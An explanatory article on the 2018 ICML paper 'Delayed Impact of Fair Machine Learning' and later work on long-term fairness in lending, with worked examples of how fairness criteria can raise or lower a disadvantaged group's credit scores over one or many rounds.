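# How "Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning", by Esther Rolf and colleagues, shaped research on long-term fairness

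## What the 2018 paper showed

Many lenders and employers use machine learning models, trained on past records, to score applicants, and accept those who score high enough. Critics have argued that such models can harm groups that are already disadvantaged. Researchers have responded with fairness criteria, which are conditions an institution must meet while it pursues profit, such as accepting two groups at the same rate. Most of these criteria are static, meaning that they compare groups within a fixed population at one moment and leave out how the decisions affect people afterwards.

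In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modeled how lending decisions later change borrowers' credit scores. They proved that a lender who follows a common static fairness criterion can lower the average score of the group it is meant to protect, in cases where a lender that only maximized profit would have raised it. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Stockholm and won one of that year's two Best Paper Awards (ICML, 2018). Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean, Esther Rolf, Max Simchowitz and Moritz Hardt wrote it while at the University of California, Berkeley. Rolf, the third author, is now an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Colorado Boulder, according to the university's page *Esther Rolf*. Liu is the corresponding author, and the paper does not state who did which part of the work.

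### Feedback before 2018

Economists had worried about such effects for decades. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury asked in the title of a 1993 article whether affirmative-action policies would eliminate negative stereotypes. In *Fair Participation via Sequential Policies* (2024), Raab, Boczar and colleagues credit them with early work on how nominally fair hiring policies can amplify an underlying inequality when people respond rationally to those policies.

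The theory behind such models is called statistical discrimination, which Hu and Chen (2017) briefly explain in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*. An employer cannot see how skilled an applicant is, so it relies on a noisy signal and its beliefs about the applicant's group. If it believes a group is less skilled, it sets a higher bar for that group's workers, who then have less reason to pay for training. Fewer of them train, and the employer's belief comes true. This can happen even if training costs both groups the same. Treating equally trained applicants equally does not solve the problem, because the groups' training already differs by the time they apply.

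Hu and Chen proposed a remedy. In their model, firms must admit both groups to a temporary labour market at equal rates, but may hire as they like in the permanent one. Each group has a reputation, the share of its members who do good work, and a better reputation makes training cheaper for the group's next generation. Equal entry raises the weaker group's reputation until the two groups match. Firms can then drop the rule, so a static criterion does lasting good under the right dynamics.

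Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a different kind of feedback loop. They modelled a police officer's daily choice between two areas as drawing a ball from an urn. The ball's colour decides the area, and any crime the officer finds there adds another ball of that colour. If the areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, and the officer's own discoveries are the only data, the probability that the officer visits the 11% area converges to 1. Adding crimes that residents report weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

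In the urn model, the problem arises because the police never learn the true rates. In Liu and colleagues' basic model, a fairness criterion can do harm even though the bank knows the true distribution of scores in each group. They also left out the strategic workers and long-run equilibria of the labour-market models, and described their framework as complementary to Hu and Chen's. Leaving these out made the model simple enough for them to compare several criteria side by side and work out exactly when each one helps.

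### The one-step model

Liu and colleagues considered two fairness criteria. Demographic parity requires the bank to select both groups at the same rate. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in both groups, which is the share of those who would succeed (by repaying a loan, for example) that the bank selects. If 60 applicants in a group would repay and the bank lends to 45 of them, the group's true positive rate is 75%. They compared both criteria with MaxUtil, the policy that maximises the bank's profit with no fairness constraint. Meeting either criterion generally requires a different score threshold for each group, which they noted may cause legal problems.

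The model has four ingredients. A group's score distribution π(x) gives the share of its members who have score x. A selection policy τ(x) gives the probability that the bank lends to someone with that score. Each score has a probability of repayment, ρ(x), which is the same for both groups. And Δ(x) is the expected change in score for a borrower who starts at x. In the lending case, repayment adds a fixed number of points and default takes a fixed number away, so Δ(x) is an average of the two, weighted by ρ(x) and 1 − ρ(x). People whom the bank turns down keep their scores, on average. The change in the group's mean score is then a sum over all scores:

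Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

A policy causes active harm if Δμ, the change in a group's average score, is negative. It causes relative harm if Δμ is lower than it would have been under the profit-maximising policy. A group can therefore suffer relative harm even if its average score rises.

Liu and colleagues plotted Δμ against the share of the group that the bank selects and called the result the outcome curve. The curve is concave, rising more and more slowly to a peak and then falling faster and faster. It has this shape because a sensible bank lends to the highest scorers first, which is best for both the bank and the group at any given number of loans. The slope at any point is the expected score change of the next person in line, and it falls because each new borrower is a worse risk than the one before.

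An example with six applicants is enough to show the pattern. In this example, repaying a loan raises an applicant's credit score by 75 points, and defaulting lowers it by 150. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Values in the last column are multiples of the profit on one repaid loan.

| Applicants selected | Repayment probability of the last one | Expected score change of the last one | Change in group mean | Bank's expected profit on the last one |
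|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +52.5 | +8.75 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | +30 | +13.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | +7.5 | +15 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −15 | +12.5 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −60 | +2.5 | −2 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −105 | −15 | −3 |

The bank profits only from the first applicant and breaks even on the second. The group would do best with three loans. If the bank stops at one, relative harm begins with the fifth loan, which leaves the group with a gain of 2.5 points instead of 8.75. If it also accepts the applicant on whom it breaks even, relative harm begins a step earlier, with the fourth. Active harm begins with the sixth loan either way. (If the bank can draw lots among applicants at the threshold, the curve crosses zero at a selection rate of about 86%.)

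A bank could go that far under demographic parity if these applicants were a small enough share of the population. Call them group A, and suppose that they make up 18% of the population and that everyone in the other 82%, group B, repays with probability 0.95. The bank earns an average of 0.75 on each loan to group B, so it would like to lend to all of them. Under demographic parity, it can do so only if it also lends to all of group A. The bank loses an average of 3 on each loan to the worst applicants in A, but weighted by group size, that loss is 0.54, less than the 0.615 it gains on the matching loans in B. It therefore lends to everybody, and group A's mean drops by 15 points. If A made up between 20% and about 27% of the population, the bank would stop at five, and if A were larger, it would stop sooner.

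Under equal opportunity, with group A still at 18% of the population, the bank lends to only five applicants in group A. The sixth is so unlikely to repay that lending to them would barely raise the group's true positive rate, which is already 94%. This would allow the bank to make very few extra loans in group B, and it would earn less on those than it would lose on the sixth applicant.

### When the criteria help and when they harm

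Liu and colleagues' first general result was a proof that the profit-maximising policy never causes active harm, provided that every loan with a positive expected profit also has a positive expected change in the borrower's score. The example meets this condition, because the bank needs a repayment probability above 0.8 to expect a profit, while the borrower needs one above only two-thirds to expect a higher score. They defended the condition on the ground that a bank loses the whole sum when a borrower defaults and makes only the interest when one repays. That is reasonable for ordinary loans, but the result depends heavily on it. A lender that earned five times as much on a repaid loan as it lost on a default would lend to all six applicants and cause active harm even without a fairness criterion.

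Either criterion can give group A a better average outcome than profit maximisation does. For demographic parity, this requires that a profit-maximising bank selects a smaller share of group A than of group B, and does not already lend to so much of group A that more lending could only hurt the group. If both conditions hold, there is a range of sizes for group A within which demographic parity increases lending to the group and improves its average outcome. A similar result holds for equal opportunity.

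Both can also cause active harm by leading the bank to lend so much to group A that the group's mean score falls. Demographic parity does this when lending to A at the rate the bank would choose for group B would lower A's mean score, and A is a small enough part of the population. As the six applicants illustrate, the bank would rather take losses on a few bad loans to A than give up many good ones to B. Equal opportunity can cause the same harm under a parallel condition. The group most exposed is therefore a small one with low scores, which is the sort of group that such rules are usually meant to help.

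Neither criterion is always safer. Liu and colleagues found settings in which demographic parity harms group A and equal opportunity helps it, and settings in which the reverse is true. They could rank the two in one special case, where the groups' score distributions have the same shape but A's is lower, the repayment rate rises linearly with the score, and lending to everyone above A's average score would still raise that average. In that case, equal opportunity improves A's scores whenever demographic parity does, and for some sizes of group A only equal opportunity avoids active harm.

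Rolf and colleagues also reported a result they called surprising. Under equal opportunity, a bank can lend to fewer people in the disadvantaged group, A, than it would with no constraint. This happens when the unconstrained bank selects a smaller share of group A than of group B and yet A has the higher true positive rate, which requires a lot of inequality within A. In the paper's toy example, 80% of group A have a score of 5 and the other 20% a score of 1, while 90% of group B have a 5 and the rest a 3. Repayment is proportional to the score, and the bank breaks even at 4, so without a constraint it lends to everyone with a 5. Group A's low scorers would rarely repay, so rejecting them barely lowers A's true positive rate, which is about 95%, against 94% for B. To equalize the rates, the bank must either refuse some applicants in A with a 5 or accept some in B with a 3. It refuses applicants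 in A if that loses less money. Demographic parity never has this effect as long as the unconstrained bank selects a smaller share of A than of B.

Softening the rules does not change the results much. If the bank instead pays a penalty for the gap between groups, its policy falls between the profit-maximising one and the fully constrained one, depending on the size of the penalty.

### The credit-score simulation

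To see whether these effects could matter at realistic values, Liu and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk credit scores from 2003, taken from a Federal Reserve report to Congress. Scores ran from 300 to 850. The two groups were black and white non-Hispanic people, and the simulation set their shares of the population at 18% and 82%. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account over the following 18 to 24 months. The researchers used these data to estimate the probability of repayment at each score, separately for each race because the relationship between score and repayment differed. Liu later posted the code as *delayedimpact*.

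The outcome depended on how much the bank lost on a default relative to its profit on a repaid loan. When the loss was four times the profit, demographic parity caused active harm to the black group, while equal opportunity caused none and gave an average score change close to that of the profit-maximising policy. When the loss was ten times the profit, neither criterion caused active harm.

Demographic parity is safer when the bank has more to lose from a default, because a very cautious bank turns down many loans that would help borrowers, and the criterion makes it grant some of them. In the six-applicant example, if a default loses the bank 10 times what a repaid loan earns, the bank needs a repayment probability of about 0.91. Without the criterion, it lends to nobody in group A, and the group gains nothing. With group B unchanged, demographic parity makes the bank lend to only two people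 in A, and the group gains 13.75 points.

The simulation used real scores and repayment records, but Liu and colleagues assumed the bank's loss ratios and the score changes, a gain of 75 points for repayment and a loss of 150 for default. No lender applied these policies, and nobody tracked borrowers' scores after a loan. The repayment rates also describe how people handled their existing accounts, and they might handle a new loan granted under a fairness rule differently. Liu and colleagues wrote that the exercise showed the applicability of their model to the real world, which seems a bit strong. It does show that the harm can appear with real score distributions and unremarkable parameters. The abridged version, *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2019), better describes the vertical axis of the same curves as the "average simulated change".

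### Underestimated scores and a direct approach

The results so far assume that the bank knows everyone's true score. Liu and colleagues also considered a bank that systematically underestimates the scores of group A. They proved that such a bank lends to fewer people in A than it would with accurate scores, under both the profit-maximising policy and demographic parity. The same holds under equal opportunity if the bank also underestimates the group's true positive rates.

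The case for fairness criteria is stronger when a bank underestimates a group's chances of repayment. If the bank in the example rates every applicant's chance 0.15 too low, it rates even the best applicant at only 0.75, and nobody gets a loan. A rule that made it lend to three people would raise the group's mean score by 15 points. Underestimation leaves more room for a criterion to help and makes it less likely that the bank will lend too much. If the bank overrates a group, it can increase lending less before it does harm. Whether a criterion helps therefore depends partly on how accurate the scores are, and Liu and colleagues argued that anyone who proposes a criterion should take measurement error into account.

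They also suggested that a bank aiming to raise group A's scores could skip the criteria and maximise Δμ for the group directly, subject to a cap on how much profit it gives up. The solution is again a threshold, with the bank lending until the group reaches the peak of its outcome curve or the bank hits the cap. In the six-person example, giving up half the profit on a single repaid loan is enough to reach the peak, which raises the group's gain from 8.75 points to 15.

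The proposal is attractive, but it has two problems. Its objective leaves out group B, so it doesn't limit the gap between the groups. The bank or its regulator also needs a good estimate of Δ(x), because an error would put the peak in the wrong place. Liu and colleagues acknowledged the second problem, saying that the proposal's value as a basis for regulation would depend on the accuracy of the outcome model.

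### What the model assumes

The whole analysis depends on an outcome model. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) highlights the assumption that the exact relation between a prediction and its later impact is already known. In practice, a lender would have to estimate this relation, and may have little data for doing so when a policy is untried.

The model also covers only one step. Liu and colleagues reasoned that designers usually have a date in mind for reviewing a system, and that over longer periods changes in the wider economy might outweigh the effect of selection. The model can be applied repeatedly, and later researchers have run similar lending models over many rounds, but a single step cannot show whether an early fall in scores leads to further falls or fades. Unlike Hu and Chen's workers, who train more or less in response to a policy, the borrowers do not react,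 and their chance of repayment at a given score stays fixed.

The model leaves the scores of people who are refused a loan unchanged. This is close to the truth for credit scores, where a refused application has little effect compared with a default. It is harder to defend if the score stands for a person's welfare, since someone may need the loan to keep a business or a home. Liu and colleagues pointed out that wrongful refusals still appear in their model as a widening gap between the groups, and they showed how to add a direct penalty for refusal. Their results still hold with this penalty if the benefit of being selected rather than refused still rises with the score and the profit-maximising policy still does the group no active harm.

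Finally, the model measures a group's welfare by its mean score, which can hide losses to individuals. When five of the six applicants receive loans, the group's average rises by 2.5 points, although one of the five borrowers can expect to lose 15 points and another 60. Liu and colleagues listed the variance of outcomes and the outcomes for individuals as topics for future work.

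## Theory of what happens after the first step

Liu and colleagues' model covers only one step, so it does not show whether an early fall in a group's average score fades, persists or grows in later rounds. Between 2018 and 2020, three teams published models that cover those later rounds. They reached different conclusions, mainly because they made different assumptions about how people respond to a loan or a refusal.

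### Repeated lending

Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, set out to extend the 2018 analysis to the long run. They describe each group by the spread of its members' repayment probabilities and follow the group's mean, μ, from round to round. In each round the lender accepts a share p₊ of the group, and those borrowers have an average repayment probability of μ₊. The next mean is

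μₜ₊₁ = β p₊ μ₊ + ν (1 − p₊)

The constant β is a little below 1 because a default does more damage than a repayment does good. The constant ν is the low level towards which people move when they are refused. In the paper's worked examples, β is 0.99 and ν is 0.2.

Suppose a group has a mean of 0.70, and the lender accepts the best 60%, who repay with an average probability of 0.9. The group's next mean is 0.61, but it would have been 0.69 if the lender had accepted everyone. Refusal does a lot of harm in this model, whereas it left scores unchanged in Liu and colleagues' basic model. With these constants, lending to anyone with a chance of repaying above ν/β, or about 20%, raises the group's next mean. With the score changes that Liu and colleagues used, the chance had to be above two-thirds. A rule that makes the lender accept more people is therefore much less likely to overshoot.

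Without such a rule, the result depends on how far ahead the lender looks. A lender that cares only about the current round sets the same threshold for both groups, and any fixed threshold pulls every group towards a single mean, so the groups converge. Williams and Kolter checked numerically, over a grid of values, that this mean is unique, but did not fully prove it. A lender that plans ahead may lend to a group at a loss if it expects the improved group to make up the loss later, and give up on a group that would take too long to improve. In one example, groups that start with a mean of 0.76 or more end at 0.976, and all others end at 0.617. Profit maximisation can therefore drive groups apart, but only if the lender plans ahead and treats each group separately. The bank in the 2018 paper looks one step ahead, so it would not cause this split.

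Williams and Kolter's main theorem is that the groups always converge if the lender's interest rate is not extreme and it follows an equal-treatment rule, which can be demographic parity, equal opportunity or one threshold for everybody. The result is strong, but the model makes it fairly easy to get because both groups have the same β and ν, so they differ only in where they start and how the lender treats them. The proof also uses a lemma that a lender never gains by setting its threshold below ν/β. Williams and Kolter prove the lemma by considering one group at a time, so the theorem may not cover the over-lending that Liu and colleagues warned of, which arises when one rule binds both groups.

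Williams and Kolter also ran the model on the TransUnion scores. With no constraint, the advantaged group improved and the disadvantaged group stagnated. Equal opportunity improved both. A single threshold made the groups equal but left both worse off than any other policy did. Demographic parity caused active harm at first but later left both groups better off than they began. Williams and Kolter offered this as evidence that early harm need not dominate the long-term outcome. However, the early harm in this simulation fell on the advantaged group, so the result doesn't show that harm to the disadvantaged group would also fade.

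The two groups no longer converge if the lender judges one less accurately than the other. Williams and Kolter added an error term, α, which is 0 if the lender ranks applicants perfectly and 1 if it is in effect choosing at random. The borrowers' average repayment probability becomes (1 − α)μ₊ + αμₜ. In the example above, an α of 0.5 lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8, and the group's next mean drops from 0.61 to 0.56. If α is the same for both groups, they still converge, but at a lower level. If it differs, they converge only in trivial cases, such as when the lender lends to nobody. "Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" showed that underestimating a group's scores strengthens the case for a fairness criterion, but in this model no equal-treatment rule is enough to make the groups converge when accuracy is unequal. Lenders' models do often perform worse for minorities.

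### Why other models disagree

Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, wrote that Liu and colleagues had raised very similar questions but followed people over only one step. In their own model, people are either qualified or not, and the institution can tell which. If π is the share of a group that is qualified, then

πₜ₊₁ = πₜ f₁ + (1 − πₜ) f₀

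where f₁ is the share of qualified people who stay qualified and f₀ the share of unqualified people who become qualified. Both depend on how many qualified and unqualified people the institution selects from the group. They can take almost any form, but they are the same for both groups.

An institution under demographic parity can equalise its selection rates by rejecting qualified people from the advantaged group or by accepting unqualified people from the disadvantaged group, and it picks whichever costs less. If it loses four times as much on an unqualified person as it earns on a qualified one, it accepts unqualified people when the disadvantaged group is less than 20% of the population. Small groups like these are also the most at risk of over-lending in the 2018 paper.

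The two methods have different long-run effects. Turning qualified people away almost always makes the groups equal, as long as qualified people are at least as likely to stay qualified as unqualified people are to become so, but it can do this by leaving everyone less qualified. Accepting unqualified people doesn't guarantee equality and may even prevent equality that would have come about without the rule. If it does bring equality to a society that would otherwise have stayed unequal, the population ends up at least as qualified as it would have been without the rule. The outcome depends on whether selection helps unqualified people catch up. Mouzannar and colleagues point out that the two sides in the American debate over "mismatch" in university admissions disagree about this same question.

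Their model also allows several stable levels of qualification under the same policy. A short-sighted institution can therefore keep two groups at different levels permanently. This can't happen in Williams and Kolter's model, where each fixed threshold leads to one level.

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, dropped two more assumptions. In their model, the institution sees only a noisy signal of who is qualified, such as a credit score, and groups may respond differently to the same decision. Each group has four probabilities that a person will be qualified in the next round, depending on whether the person is qualified now and whether they are accepted. Acceptance can make people complacent (the "lack of motivation" effect) or give them resources and encouragement (the "leg-up" effect).

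They first considered groups whose scores are equally informative but whose responses differ. Demographic parity and equal opportunity both narrow the long-run gap between the groups' shares of qualified people if the leg-up effect dominates, and both widen it if lack of motivation does. In one randomly generated example where lack of motivation dominated, the gap was 18 percentage points with no constraint, 21 under equal opportunity and 28 under demographic parity. In an example where the leg-up effect dominated, the gap was 41 points with no constraint, 35 under equal opportunity and 29 under demographic parity. The disadvantaged group still had the smaller share of qualified people in every case.

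The results change again if the groups respond alike but the signal is biased, so that unqualified members of one group tend to get lower scores. If the leg-up effect dominates and accepting qualified people brings a large enough benefit, equal opportunity always narrows the gap. Demographic parity may narrow it or make the other group the less qualified one. If the two groups would have become equally qualified without either criterion, imposing one creates a gap whenever their signals differ.

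Williams and Kolter's optimism is easier to understand in these terms, because they assume in effect that a loan gives nearly everyone a leg-up, and the same one in both groups. None of the three papers establishes whether this is true of real borrowers. Zhang and colleagues used real credit scores but simulated the responses, and they acknowledged that the probabilities can be extremely hard to measure and that small changes in them can reverse a conclusion. They also found that, whichever criterion is used, raising any of a group's four probabilities, for example by supporting borrowers after they receive a loan, always raises the share of the group that ends up qualified.

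### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, took a more general approach. They called a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, for instance, which makes default more likely. Instead of modelling the people involved, they wrote D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when an institution deploys a model with parameters θ. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on a data point Z, the performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

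PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

An optimal point is a model with the lowest performative risk. A stable point is a model with the lowest loss on the data it brings about, with those data held fixed, so retraining on them gives the same model. The two usually differ because at an optimal point the institution also uses its power to change the data.

Many institutions simply retrain on the latest data whenever their models go out of date. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable point if

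ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. β limits how fast the loss's gradient can change, and is unrelated to Williams and Kolter's β. Roughly, the condition requires that people not react too strongly to the model. If it fails, retraining can cycle forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research that followed, gives the same condition.

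None of these definitions includes anyone's welfare. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate them with a biased coin, but the same formula can describe borrowers. Suppose a lender predicts a repayment rate of 0.5 + θ for one group and 0.5 − θ for a second group of equal size. If the lender treats everyone alike (θ = 0), the true rates are 0.7 and 0.3. As θ rises, the first rate goes up by 0.2θ and the second goes down by the same amount. Retraining takes θ from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.24, and eventually to 0.25. At this stable point, the lender predicts 75% and 25%, and both predictions are correct. But the predictions have lowered the second group's repayment rate from 30% to 25%. At the optimal point, where θ is a third, that rate is only 23%.

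A stable model can be bad even for the institution that uses it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where the only stable point has the highest performative risk of any model, and retraining still converges to it.

*Performative Prediction* gives only weak support for reading it as a sequel to the delayed-impact paper, although Moritz Hardt co-wrote both. It cites the earlier paper once, in a list of three examples of growing interest in "classification dynamics" among fairness researchers. Its theory doesn't use outcome curves or compare groups. Its case study comes from strategic classification, the study of people who change their features to get a better decision, on which Hardt had co-written a paper in 2016. Liu, Perdomo, Zrnic and Hardt also worked together on WhyNot, a simulation package released in 2020. Ideas may well have passed between the projects, but the citation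 shows only that Perdomo and colleagues knew the earlier paper and thought it relevant.

### When a fairer policy costs the lender less

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) explicitly combined the two lines of work. They took the score changes from the 2018 paper, added a possible drop in score after a refusal, and treated the result as a case of performative prediction. A lender usually chooses between profit and fairness using past data, where more of one means less of the other. Valdrighi and colleagues asked whether this trade-off remains after the chosen policy has changed the population.

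The trade-off between the lender's profit and the worse-off group's welfare can disappear after the first step. Suppose a lender makes a loan to an applicant on whom it expects to just break even. If the applicant repays, their score rises and they become a profitable customer. If they default, their score falls, and the lender can refuse them next time and lose nothing more. So if the lender counts only the gains and losses on loans it makes, a slightly lower threshold improves its later results whenever repayment raises scores at all. For a policy that puts little or no weight on fairness, there is then a fairer one that does at least as well for both the lender and the worse-off group after deployment, and better for one of them.

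Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the same credit data, with a default costing the lender five times what a repaid loan earned. Repayment and default changed scores by the same amounts as in the 2018 simulation, and refused applicants lost 50 points. Every fairness weight below about 0.19 (on a scale from 0 to 1) was worse than some fairer alternative. At that weight, the threshold for black applicants fell from 655 to about 580, and the threshold for white applicants did not change.

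This result does not vindicate demographic parity, because it uses a Rawlsian measure of fairness. That measure depends only on the worse-off group, so it never leads the lender to accept fewer people from either group. When the aim was instead to close the gap in refusal rates, which amounts to demographic parity, the lender also raised the threshold for white applicants, to about 700 at some weights. Its later losses were then lowest with no weight on fairness. The comparison also covers only the lender's losses on the population after scores have changed, so it omits the cost of defaults on the loans that changed them. That cost is negligible for applicants just below the break-even point, but it grows as the threshold falls.

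The lender can also gain because borrowers become worse off. This happens if the lender measures its performance by accuracy and counts refusing someone who would have repaid as an error. If an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, the lender will be wrong half the time whatever it decides. If the applicant gets a loan, defaults and drops to a 20% chance, the lender can refuse them next time and be wrong only 20% of the time. To isolate this effect, Valdrighi and colleagues ran a simulation in which scores could fall after a default but never rise. As they increased the weight on fairness from zero, black applicants became less creditworthy and the lender's accuracy improved. There was no such gain on a measure based only on the loans the lender made. A lender therefore can't show that a fairness rule helped borrowers just by reporting better accuracy.

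### Estimating the dynamics

All these results depend on some knowledge of how decisions affect people. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, rewrote the 2018 lending model as a causal graph, which shows which variables influence others, with an equation for each variable. They called the original paper's premise that the bank knows all of these equations "a very strong assumption". A real bank learns about repayment only from people it has lent to, so it has the least data on low scorers, whom a fairness rule might lead it to accept.

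The graph helps with this problem by showing which variables the bank must adjust for when it uses old records to predict the effects of a new policy. On simulated records from a profit-maximising bank, an estimator that made this adjustment had smaller errors than ordinary regression and led to better policies. But the estimator requires some randomness in the bank's past decisions, so that a few low scorers have received loans.

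Creager and colleagues also ran the model for several rounds using repayment rates pooled across the two groups instead of each group's own. This error barely affected the bank's profits but had a larger effect on the groups' score changes. A bank that watches only its profits could easily miss that its forecasts for borrowers are wrong.

Weber and colleagues tried to do without a known outcome model. Their algorithm ELF, from *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, learns from records of how earlier decisions affected people. The user chooses a delayed-impact condition and a tolerance, say 5%, and ELF keeps the probability of returning a model that violates the condition below that tolerance. This guarantee is closer to what a regulator would want than a theorem about an assumed population, but it requires that someone has already collected the records.

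By 2025 long-term fairness had its own survey, *Long-term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, by Gohar, Tang and colleagues. Valdrighi and colleagues, who describe long-term fairness as the study of fair decisions that reshape the population, refer readers to the survey for full coverage. They list "Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" first among the sources for one of the field's central findings, that fairness imposed in each round may fail over the whole period or even do harm. Zhang and colleagues classify the paper more narrowly, with models that examine only one-step effects, and Creager and colleagues place it under short-term dynamics.

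Researchers have not agreed on how to measure long-term fairness. Williams and Kolter, and Mouzannar and colleagues, looked at whether groups end up equal. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) proposes instead that groups should make equal average gains in qualifications over time. If one group starts behind, equal gains would leave it just as far behind.

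## Simulations that run the lending model over many rounds

The long-run theory's conclusions depend on its assumptions, and its equations become hard to solve once people can apply repeatedly and a lender adjusts to the results of its own loans. In *Fairness Is Not Static*, D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) at Google instead simulated the lending model from the delayed-impact paper over many rounds. A lender that followed equal opportunity widened the credit gap between two groups but also gave the disadvantaged group many more loans.

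### Why simulate

Researchers usually check a model's fairness on a test set, which consists of past records held back from training. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, a post on Google's research blog, gave two reasons why this can mislead when decisions affect later data. The test set may lack outcomes for applicants the bank refused, and because it is fixed, it can't reflect how the bank's decisions change later applicants' scores. In a simulation, researchers can look up whether a refused applicant would have repaid, or replay the same moment with a different decision.

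The team released its software, also called ML-fairness-gym. It extends OpenAI's Gym, a toolkit for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. At each step an agent, such as a bank, makes a decision, the simulated population changes in response, and the agent sees part of the result.

The paper covers three settings that earlier researchers had studied. The lending setting comes from the delayed-impact paper. In the college setting, students can change their features to get in, such as by taking preparation courses. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that this costs some students more than others. In the third setting, an agent divides limited attention among several sites and discovers incidents only where it looks, much as in Ensign and colleagues' model of policing.

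### The lending experiment

In the lending setting, applicants come to the bank one at a time. The bank sees which of two groups each applicant belongs to and their credit score, a whole number on a short scale. Group 2 starts with lower scores on average. As in the 2018 model, people with higher scores are more likely to repay, and scores rise after a repayment and fall after a default. But borrowers now stay in the population and may apply again, so each loan slightly changes the pool of future applicants.

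D'Amour and colleagues compared a lender that maximised its immediate profit with one that did the same while satisfying equal opportunity in every round. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, point out that the equal-opportunity lender knew the true score distributions and repayment probabilities. Bad estimates therefore can't explain the harm it did.

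That lender sometimes set a lower threshold for group 2 than the profit-maximising lender would have. Srinivasan reported that, as a result, group 2's scores fell more than group 1's, and the gap in average repayment probability ended up wider than under profit maximisation. Group 2 also received significantly more loans. Srinivasan concluded that one could call the policy worse or better for group 2, depending on whether one measures welfare by credit scores or by loans received.

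Neither measure shows how much the loans helped or harmed borrowers, and choosing between the two lenders requires knowing that. A count of loans, for instance, treats a loan that leaves the borrower with a debt they can't pay the same as any other.

The result seems to conflict with the 2018 credit-score simulation, in which equal opportunity caused no active harm. Srinivasan presented the over-lending as something Liu and colleagues had already found. Their theorems do show that equal opportunity can cause active harm under some conditions, but their simulation did not. The two simulations used different populations and score scales, and the earlier one stopped after a single round. The analyses also focused on different outcomes. A gap between groups can widen while both groups' scores rise, so a wider gap does not always mean active harm, although in this case group 2's scores did fall.

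Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024) later simulated 10,000 steps of the lending model in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* and got the opposite result, which shows how much the settings matter. The credit gap was 2.71 under equal opportunity and 3.08 under profit maximisation. They measured the gap as the distance between the two groups' score distributions rather than as a difference in repayment probability, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the reversal.

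Another of their results suggests a better explanation. A lender they trained with their own method reached a true positive rate of 100% in both groups. Repayment in this model is partly random, so the lender must have approved practically everyone with any real chance of repaying. But it earned only about 3% less than the profit-maximising lender, and the credit gap was just 2.22. If a bank can lend that freely and lose so little profit, and the gap shrinks when it does, a fairness rule is unlikely to push it into harmful over-lending.

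In the same run, the equal-opportunity lender earned slightly more than the "profit-maximising" one, 3,794 against 3,671, although the margins of error overlap. In a second version, where repayment also depended on a trait that the score didn't capture, the equal-opportunity lender's lead was clearer, at 1,972 against 1,840. Yu and colleagues also found that the equal-opportunity lender made more money. This can happen because the profit-maximising lender considers only the current loan, not the later profits from marginal borrowers that Valdrighi and colleagues described. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, though, the equal-opportunity lender knew the true repayment probabilities, which may explain some of its advantage.

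### Equal every year, unequal overall

D'Amour and colleagues also found that equal true positive rates in every round do not guarantee equal rates overall. Suppose a lender meets the criterion exactly in each of two years. The table shows how many of the applicants who would have repaid got a loan.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
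| Both years | 68 of 120 (57%) | 100 of 120 (83%) |

A group's overall rate is the average of its yearly rates, weighted by how many of its good applicants applied each year. Five-sixths of group 1's good applicants applied in the strict year, while five-sixths of group 2's applied in the generous year. The overall rates would match if the lender had been equally generous in both years, or if both groups' good applicants had been split between the two years in the same proportions. Neither is likely when loans keep changing people's scores, because the number of good applicants and the best threshold also change. Srinivasan called the result an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears or reverses in the whole.

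The yearly rates are the natural ones for judging a particular decision, because in each year a good applicant had the same chance of a loan regardless of group. Someone who cares about access to credit over the whole period would look at the totals.

Equal opportunity can still greatly narrow the gap between groups in overall true positive rates. In Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' run, those rates were 92% for group 1 and 32% for group 2 under profit maximisation, a gap of 60 percentage points. Under equal opportunity they were 83% and 73%, a gap of 10 points.

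### When refusals change who applies

In all these runs, people keep applying however the bank treats them. *Simulating Eutopia*, by Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), drops that assumption. Its simulator, Eutopia, has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting characteristics come from a dataset on adult incomes, and the men start out wealthier. Each person has a fixed loan size, probability of default and gain from a repaid loan. A group applies more often when it is richer than average and when the lender has recently approved its members, so a group that keeps getting refused gradually stops applying.

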